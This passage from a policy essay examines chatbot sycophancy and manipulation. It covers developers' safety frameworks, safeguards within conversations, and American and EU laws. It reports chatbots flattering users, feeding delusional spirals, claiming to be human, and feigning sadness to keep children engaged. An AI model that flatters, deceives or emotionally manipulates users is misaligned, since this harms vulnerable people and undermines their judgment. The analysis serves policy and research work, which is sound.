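Developers would also have to know how the tenant would have rated the flattering draft if she had been in the state of mind the plain draft would have produced. Nobody can observe this. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that when more than one step is involved, experiments alone cannot identify the effects their method needs. They suggest approximations, such as simulating how people would change under a trustworthy default system, or treating the user's state as fixed from the start. The latter works only if people change little, which is a poor assumption for a conversation of several hundred turns.

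Even a system with no incentive to change people can change them by accident. In the recommender simulation, topics chosen at random still caused some drift. The method is therefore safe only where accidental influence rarely does harm. The researchers suggest that political beliefs may be fairly robust to such influence because people are influenced from many directions. Someone who discusses an idea only with a chatbot lacks that protection.

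### Persuasion in developers' release policies

Large developers test new models for a few severe dangers, but they disagree about whether to include persuasion. In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, has three tracked categories, none of which is persuasion.

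OpenAI explained that its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already prohibits using its products to manipulate political views, and that it builds in safeguards to enforce this. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted and rejected this explanation in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He had thought the persuasion category was one of the best features of the framework's first version, and one that other laboratories' frameworks lacked. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators instead of a core risk.

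A ban on political manipulation applies to customers who set out to manipulate people, but not to a model that has learned to flatter users without being asked. OpenAI began releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o update nine days after it dropped the persuasion category from its Preparedness Framework. Keeping the category would probably not have prevented this, because testing how well a model argues doesn't measure how readily it agrees with users. OpenAI added release checks after the update, and these now handle part of the problem outside the framework.

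Fortune also reported a different criticism from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher: the new framework no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. Hackenburg and colleagues found that further training can make a small model as persuasive as a much larger one, so a test of the original model may reveal little about a version trained to persuade.

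In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its own framework. A model that reaches such a level could cause severe harm unless the company takes precautions. The company told Axios that it had developed a new set of tests that included human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

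Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) keeps the manipulation threshold but marks it "exploratory", because research on manipulation as a severe risk is new. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, and harm "at severe scale" could reasonably result. Before releasing such a model to the public, Google would have to prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

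The policy has two weak points. First, Google classifies manipulation as misuse, meaning harm done by people who exploit a model. That fits a propaganda campaign better than the case of a lonely user whom nobody meant to mislead. Second, when Google judges the remaining risk, it may consider that a rival's equally capable model has weaker safeguards, since releasing its own model would then add little danger. If every company reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them.

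Google recommends only moderate security against theft of a manipulative model because it thinks the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. This reasoning resembles Christiano's argument about latency, and both depend on someone noticing the harm in time.

Manipulation is also harder to test for before release than many other dangers. Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of manipulative phrases in a model's replies did not reliably predict how many people changed their minds, so developers cannot rely on counting them, though doing so is inexpensive and puts nobody at risk. Measuring actual influence requires human participants, and ethical limits keep researchers from exposing them to serious harm. Banning persuasive ability as such would also hold back models that talk people out of conspiracy theories.

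### Safeguards during a conversation

Once a product is in use, the company can scan conversations for signs of harm. A classifier that judges one message at a time is poor at detecting harm that builds up, but it becomes much more useful if the company adds up its results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it wrongly flags 1 in 100 ordinary messages and flags 10 in 100 messages in a delusional spiral. A single flag would be weak evidence, but over 200 messages an ordinary conversation would collect about 2 flags and a spiral about 20. If the company intervened at 8 flags, it would catch nearly every spiral and disturb only about one ordinary conversation in 1,000.

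In practice, a classifier can repeat the same error throughout a conversation. A novelist writing about a conspiracy, for example, may trigger false alarms all evening. Even so, existing tools can probably detect some delusional spirals. When Adler ran OpenAI's classifiers on Allan Brooks's conversation after it ended, they repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages.

Scanning whole conversations requires a company to analyse, and probably keep, the most intimate text it holds. Users may also disagree with what the company does next. When ChatGPT began switching some emotional conversations to another model in September 2025, people who had chosen GPT-4o saw this as overriding their choice.

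Crisis referrals are less intrusive. California's SB 243, in effect since January 2026, requires companies that operate companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicidal users that includes referring them to a hotline or text line. Referral alone is not enough. By the companies' own accounts, Adam Raine and Jonathan Gavalas both received many referrals, and their conversations continued. According to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), Oregon's law will, from 2027, require further intervention, based on clinical expertise, when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis information.

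From July 2027, companies must also report to California each year how many referrals they issued. The count will be hard to interpret because it could rise if more users are in crisis, if detection improves or if false alarms increase. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) doesn't require companies to report how many people contacted the services they were referred to and what happened to them, which would be more useful.

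SB 243 also requires companies to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The research gives little reason to expect these reminders to do much. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, adults who had conversations of five to ten minutes each weekday showed signs of dependence, and those conversations were too short for a three-hourly reminder to appear.

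Telling users they are talking to an AI is the most common requirement, and all 12 state laws that Tobey and colleagues compare include it. The notice may prevent some deception, but it doesn't seem to weaken a chatbot's influence much. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattering advice swayed people just as much when they believed it came from an AI. Wongbandue's chat included a notice, and he still set off for New York. The users whose logs Moore and colleagues studied generally knew they were talking to an AI, and believed it was conscious. A notice that the chatbot tends to agree with people might help more. In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, knowing about this tendency reduced the risk of a spiral but didn't eliminate it.

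Age checks determine who receives the stronger protections. Under California's SB 243, a company had special duties towards a minor only if it knew the user's age, which gave companies a reason not to find out. SB 1119, signed on 10 September 2026, changed this. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that companies will have to determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. The phone's operating system will send apps the user's age bracket. The state's proposed rules for websites would accept an estimate from a face scan, a government document, or a cryptographic method that reveals only whether someone is a minor. A user's own statement of her age would not be enough.

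Age checks also burden adults. If a face scan mistook 2 per cent of adults for minors, 200,000 of a service's 10 million adult users would have to provide further evidence of their age or accept a child's version. People who want to discuss an illness or a marriage anonymously may be the least willing to identify themselves. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that the state's new law responds to this concern by requiring companies to offer a method that does not rely on government identification and to delete the age data afterwards.

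Parental controls depend on a parent knowing that a child's chatbot use may need controlling. Adam Raine's family thought of ChatGPT as a study tool. SB 1119 requires a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm either to notify a linked parent or to give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. Allowing either option seems sensible, because some teenagers confide in a chatbot about problems with their parents and might stop if they expected it to report them, but it also means that a parent may never hear of the danger.

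SB 1119 also requires companies to turn off persistent memory by default for children. There are good privacy reasons to limit memory, but this default may target the wrong feature for reducing dependence. Warmth mattered far more than memory in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, though that trial was short and involved adults.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union prohibits some manipulation outright. Under Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, nobody may sell or use an AI system that meets all of the following conditions:

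- It deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These have the aim or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- The person therefore makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to, to that person or to others.

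A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €700 million.

The European Commission first proposed to ban only subliminal techniques, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* traces how amendments from the European Parliament added manipulation and deception. Although the prohibition uses the word "purposefully", the Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain that no human has to intend the manipulation. One example is a system that learns manipulative techniques because they earn approval in training on human feedback, as happened in simulations by Williams and colleagues. The prohibition does not cover incidental manipulation if the company has taken suitable precautions.

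The requirement of significant harm excludes most of the influence researchers have measured. If a chatbot flatters the tenant into sending a harsher letter and she loses some goodwill, it has probably not broken Article 5. If it makes her more certain of her view and she does nothing, there is no decision to examine. Akbulut and colleagues argue that tests should go further than the law and count manipulation as harmful in itself, partly because slight harm to each person may add up to large harm to a society. The harm requirement also protects free expression, because without it regulators could try to apply the ban to emotional appeals by charities or political campaigns.

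For the worst cases, Article 5 may be easier to use than an American lawsuit over a death. An authority still has to show that the person would otherwise have decided differently, an effect nobody has measured. But the European Commission requires only a "plausible causal link" and reasonably likely harm, so an authority can act on evidence about a product before anyone is hurt. The person harmed may also be someone other than the user, as Soelberg's mother was. However, the Commission says authorities should interpret the prohibitions narrowly because the fines are so high.

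Article 5 gained two more prohibitions on 2 December 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they grew out of concern about "nudifier" apps and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and they do not address persuasion in chat.

### The EU code of practice

The EU has a separate code for companies that build general-purpose models. The European Commission describes it as a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, and its safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. That chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires every signatory to consider four risks: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company that signs must therefore assess manipulation even if it has removed persuasion from its own framework.

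The code defines this risk as the "strategic distortion" of what people believe or do, aimed at either very large numbers of people or important decision-makers. It highlights long exchanges in which people can't detect the influence. This definition fits a covert political campaign better than it fits accidental flattery, although signatories must also consider risks to public mental health when they compile their own lists of risks. The code applies to the makers of advanced models, so a small company that builds a companion app on someone else's model has no duties under the safety chapter.

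### American laws on companion chatbots

American state laws have concentrated on companion chatbots and children. By September 2026, 12 states had passed such laws. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were in effect, and the other nine were due to take effect in 2027.

| Law | In effect | Main rules on influence | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Crisis protocol; AI notice; break reminders for known minors | Anyone injured by a violation |
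| California, SB 1119 ("Adam's Law") | January 2027, most duties from July | Age checks; risk assessments; audits; memory and push notifications off by default for children | Public prosecutors; children who suffer actual harm, and their parents |
| New York, S9051B | January 2027 | Twelve kinds of chatbot feature banned for users under 18 | State attorney general |

California defines a companion chatbot as any system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, so Eichen and Leong expect the definition to include some general-purpose assistants. That seems right, since most people who use AI for emotional support use an ordinary chatbot.

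Legislators weakened both Californian laws before passing them. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* describes an earlier version of that bill, which would have required companies to take steps against unpredictable rewards and the encouragement of heavier use, and to conduct regular audits. Industry groups opposed it, and the final text contains none of these requirements. SB 1119 does require audits, and the lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury. But legislators removed a yearly public report on the audits from the bill (CalMatters, 2026). The attorney general can obtain an audit only for cause and must keep it confidential, so parents and researchers may not learn what the auditors found.

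New York's law, signed on 28 October 2026, directly regulates how chatbots talk to users. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) lists simulated emotions, flattery, personal opinions and the use of what a child confided earlier among the restricted features. The sponsor's memo describes chatbots that feign sadness when a young user leaves, much like the farewells that De Freitas and colleagues collected. If a company breaks the law, the attorney general can seek damages and ask for the chatbot to be shut down and data to be destroyed (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

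Of these rules, New York's best match the experimental findings, since warmth and agreement had clearer effects than memory or long sessions. They may be hard to enforce because chatbots often agree with users in neutral, academic-sounding language, which an inspector looking for compliments would miss. The restrictions could also make a chatbot less helpful, for instance if a teenager asks for an honest opinion or needs some warmth before she will accept a crisis number.

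Rules that restrict what a chatbot may write are open to challenge on free speech grounds. Judge Conway left open whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. If higher courts decide it is, a ban on simulated emotion or personal opinions will be harder to defend than a duty to maintain a crisis protocol. Meanwhile, the eight states that sued OpenAI in October are relying on general consumer protection law.

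Most of the stronger protections apply only to users under 18, although Wongbandue was 76, Soelberg 56 and Gavalas 36. One reason for this limit is that adults are entitled to choose a flattering companion, just as they may choose flattering friends. A few rules protect adults without taking away that choice. For example, Washington's law will require companies to prevent a chatbot from telling any user that it is human, as Meta's chatbot told Wongbandue.
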